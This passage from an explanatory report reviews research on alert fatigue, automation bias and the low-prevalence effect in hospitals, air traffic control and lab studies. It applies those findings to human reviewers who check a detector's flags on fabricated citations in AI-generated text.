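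*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports clearer signs of habit. At a hospital in Alabama, doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, even though each alert halted the order until they responded. The override rate was almost the same for potentially life-threatening reactions (98.5%) as for milder ones (98.9%). Doctors there said they could often predict a false alert and would choose a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default option.

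### Overload or desensitization?

Alert fatigue could develop in at least two ways. People may receive more alerts than they can sort through, especially if many carry no useful information. Or they may get used to an alert, so that it gradually loses its effect. Removing useless alerts would help with overload, while changing an alert's appearance might help with desensitization.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations using three and a half years of records from a network of New York health centers. The data covered 112 primary care clinicians, about 1.27 million reminders for recommended care (such as vaccinations), and about 326,000 drug alerts. The researchers compared each clinician's acceptance rate with the number of patients and visits, how ill the patients were, the number of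 alerts per visit, and how many were repeats, meaning alerts the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%) and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. These are relative reductions, so a rate of 20% would fall to 14% with one more reminder per visit, or to 18% with a five-point increase in the share of repeats. The number of patients and visits made no clear difference.

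If the extra reminders caused this drop, adding one could reduce the total number that clinicians accept. At three reminders per visit and a 20% acceptance rate, a clinician accepts an average of 0.60 per visit. At four reminders and 14%, the average is 0.56.

The study can't establish that cause because it compared different clinicians instead of changing the number of reminders each one received. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, the opposite of what overload predicts. This suggests that the clinicians or their patients differed in ways the data did not capture. The researchers also had to use repeats as a stand-in for useless alerts because they could not judge over a million alerts by hand. Drug alerts showed a similar pattern, but those results were less certain because clinicians accepted less than 1% of the alerts.

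To test for desensitization, the group followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The data therefore supported overload, but six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization.

Other studies did find a decline over time. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, studied 2.7 million drug alerts at the Seoul hospital over 18 months. Doctors overrode 61.9% of them overall. The rate began to rise after a year and averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. It rose more among doctors who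 received more alerts. That pattern fits both explanations, since those doctors also had more chances to get used to the alerts.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching.

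Matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes the true alarms from the false ones. If a share p of alarms is true and a person responds to a random share p of them, the share of correct decisions is

p² + (1 − p)²

If 25% of alarms are real and a person responds to a random 25% of them, they make the right decision 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% if they ignore every alarm. They also miss three quarters of the real problems. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, responding to every alarm is better than either strategy, as Chow's rule implies.

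Slow or missing responses to alarms can be reasonable. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, found that people responded more slowly as precision fell, and that this was close to the best strategy given the experiment's rewards and penalties. A reviewer who earns more by closing cases quickly may ignore flags for the same reason, even when not tired.

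*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports the experiments most relevant to a review desk. The 256 participants worked in a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm warned of faulty products while they did other tasks. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were correct. The table gives the results at the two extremes for each experiment.

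| Could people check an alarm? | Other work | 10% of alarms right | 90% of alarms right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | One task | Ignored about 84% of alarms | Acted on almost all |
| Yes, in about 8 seconds | One task | Checked almost all | Usually acted without checking |
| Yes, in about 14 seconds | One task | Checked most | Half the group acted on nearly all without checking |
| Yes | Two tasks | Ignored most | Usually acted without checking |

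When people had no way to check their alarms, 16 of the 35 whose alarms were right at most half the time ignored more than 90% of them. This "cry wolf" effect almost disappeared when people could check. It stayed small when checking took nearly twice as long, but partly returned when people had more other work.

The probe from earlier sections has 27% precision at a 5% base rate, close to the 30% group's. In that group, checking was the most common response even among people with two other tasks. This suggests reviewers could keep checking the probe's flags, at least for a while. At a 1% base rate, the probe's precision is 7%, and people under pressure may begin to ignore its flags.

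Checking also took time from other work. Among people whose alarms were right at most half the time, those who could check completed about 61 orders in their other task, compared with 75 for those who couldn't.

### Why a false alarm can do more harm than a miss

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students tracked a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. Some had no alarm. One group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded falsely 32 times, and another's never sounded falsely but missed 32 failures.

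| Alarm | Average time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds |
| 32 misses, no false alarms | 0.88 seconds |
| 32 false alarms, no misses | 1.91 seconds |

People who received false alarms responded more slowly than people with no alarm, and were also worse at telling failures from normal readings. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. Yet they tracked the target less accurately during those periods than people with a perfect alarm did, which suggests that they kept watching the gauge because false alarms had made them distrust the alarm even when it was silent.

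The groups had only about eight people each, but a newer set of driving experiments suggests the same thing. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, early warnings helped people find road hazards about 0.4 seconds faster, even when only 80% of the warnings were reliable. When the errors included false alarms, people no longer benefited, though hazards also appeared at a different rate in that experiment.

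The cost of a false alarm, C_FP, normally covers the time someone spends on it, but given these results it should also include any harm from a slower or less careful response to later alarms. An operator that ignores this harm will set the threshold too low.

### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

False alarms don't always have this effect. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Across five control centers, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them, and their aircraft did not come too close more often.

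Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They already watch the aircraft on radar, so an alert probably adds to a judgment they are already making. They may also be able to check an alert with a glance, as Manzey and colleagues' participants could check theirs with a few clicks. A reviewer who opens a flagged court citation usually has no prior knowledge of the case.

These alerts were also much more precise (53%) than many hospital alerts, so the result may not apply to worse alarms. Some air traffic alerts are less precise. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 91% of the warnings about low-flying aircraft at en-route centers were nuisance alerts. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts (99%) in West African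 airspace to be false.

### Accepting the machine's verdict without checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports even when other evidence contradicts it or a check would show it is wrong. A reviewer with this bias might delete a real citation because a detector flagged it.

Higher precision can encourage people to accept alarms without checking them. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, people made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% of the alarms were right, but on 87% when 90% were right. They did better with the less precise alarm because they checked it almost every time, and each check showed for certain whether the alarm was right. At 90% precision, most decisions to skip the check were reasonable, since a check took time and would usually have confirmed the alarm. This reliance on a good alarm is therefore only a mild form of automation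 bias.

Participants in Dixon and colleagues' study agreed with 35% of the false alarms, even though they had the gauge in front of them, which the researchers had deliberately made hard to read. A reviewer may likewise defer to a detector when the evidence takes effort to interpret, such as a long judgment that might or might not support a legal claim. In Jain and colleagues' study, reviewers who could see an AI system's verdict also relied on it too much.

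Adding a second automatic checker could therefore replace one human error with another. In the earlier workload example, 73% of the flags that reach people after the second check are correct, which is close to the rate in Manzey and colleagues' 70% group. People in that group who had two other tasks accepted most alarms without checking. If reviewers did the same with all 17,860 flags, they would reject about 4,900 correct answers. The operator could require reviewers to record what they searched and found before marking a detail as fabricated, which would at least make unchecked decisions visible.

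### Missing errors because they are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe et al. in which people searched images for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half the images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and airport security staff are affected too, so training does not prevent the effect.

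Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, people can mostly still tell them from other items but demand more evidence before reporting one. They may also stop searching too soon. Lapses of attention matter too, and Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) consider them the main cause of missed targets in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Their 60 participants looked for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of searches.

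A detector can reduce this problem for reviewers by giving them a queue in which errors are more common. But the auditors who check unflagged details will see few errors, because only about 1.6% of those details are fabricated.

In the earlier audit example, the 16 fabrications that auditors found implied a recall of 72%. If they had missed 30% of the fabrications in their sample, the true number would be about 23 and recall would be 64%. Looking up a citation is more methodical than searching an image, so auditors might miss fewer. They are probably most likely to miss fabrications when they rely on whether a detail looks plausible. Mixing flagged and unflagged details in one unlabeled queue would make fabrications more common among the details auditors check and hide the detector's verdict from them.

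Feedback can distort how readily people report problems. In research that Caruso and colleagues review, people looking for rare road hazards became less willing to report them, but only when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. In a mammography task, by contrast, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them report too many cancers. A desk that tells reviewers about every false flag, but seldom about fabrications they missed, could push them towards approving everything.

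### What has reduced the harm

The obvious remedy is to retire irrelevant alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Simpao et al. in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a children's hospital did this for drug-interaction alerts. The share of alerts they accepted therefore doubled, from 7% to 14%.

A lower override rate after a hospital removes alerts doesn't prove that its pharmacists are paying more attention. Suppose they receive 1,000 alerts and accept 70. If the hospital removes 500 alerts that they always override, they will still accept 70 of the remaining 500. The override rate will fall from 93% to 86%, even though the pharmacists respond to those alerts exactly as before. They would still save the time they had spent on the 500 useless alerts. To show that attention improved, the hospital would have to compare responses to the same kinds of relevant alert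 before and after the change.

Masud and colleagues looked for allergy alerts that a hospital could safely remove. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52% the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy. The group suggests that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts. However, in their data, 718 of the 1,074 alerts that prescribers accepted were for drugs the patient had already received. Suppressing all 70% would remove about two thirds of the alerts that changed a decision. Before doing so, the hospital would need to know how many of those decisions protected a patient.

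A system that checks AI text could prevent many repeat alarms in a similar way. Once a reviewer has confirmed that a court case exists, the system can store the result and stop flagging the name. It should still flag a new claim about what the court decided, because the stored check doesn't cover that.

Ranking alerts by severity has less direct support. At the Alabama hospital, every allergy alert interrupted the doctor, and doctors responded almost the same way however serious the reaction was. Doctors might take interruptions more seriously if only the most serious alerts interrupted them, but Masud and colleagues did not test this. In a 2014 experiment cited by Manzey and colleagues, people who had no other information made better decisions when alarms showed how likely a problem was. A calibrated detector could grade its alarms in the same way, for example by marking citations as "possibly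 invented" or "probably invented".

Displaying alerts without interrupting the user is also promising but unproven. As a doctor types an order, the Seoul system shows a message below it, color-coded by seriousness, and the doctor can continue without responding. Yoo and colleagues' logs show that emergency doctors there overrode 52% of allergy alerts, compared with 98.9% in Alabama, where alerts interrupted doctors. But the hospitals, patients and alert rules differed, and Park and colleagues' reading of the Seoul records suggests that the logs missed many overrides. Cha and colleagues warn that alerts that don't interrupt may be less effective.

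Rare errors have proved especially hard to address. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe et al. tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, worked, and these also raised false alarms. At a review desk, the extra false alarms would do less damage if reviewers had to confirm each suspected error in an outside source before acting on it.

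### How a review desk differs from a hospital ward

Hospital override rates are a poor forecast of how many flags a reviewer would dismiss. An alert interrupts a doctor who is treating a patient, and dismissing it lets the doctor continue, whereas checking flags is the reviewer's job. Many overrides also reflect information that the doctor has and the software lacks, such as that the patient has taken the drug safely for years. A reviewer more often has to find the answer elsewhere.

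They may be a better guide for a lawyer who sees flags while drafting a brief with an AI tool. Like a doctor, the lawyer is busy with another task, and may know some of the cited cases well enough to dismiss a flag at once. Repeated flags on familiar cases could make the lawyer more likely to dismiss a flag on *Varghese*.

Manzey and colleagues' experiments are closer to the work of a review desk, but their participants were students who made only 100 or 200 decisions after practice, over minutes rather than months. Each check also gave a definite answer, and reviewers whose searches are often inconclusive may lose patience sooner. If an operator responds to a growing backlog by requiring each reviewer to clear more flags per hour, the pressure could lead reviewers to ignore flags when precision is low and accept them unchecked when it is high.

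An operator could test for this by adding known fabrications and known genuine details to the queue. If reviewers caught fewer of the planted fabrications over time, that would suggest fatigue, and if they rejected more of the genuine details, that would suggest automation bias or excessive caution. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people screen each image, so they may be more useful for measuring these problems than for fixing them. The operator would also have to remove every planted fabrication before the text reached a user.
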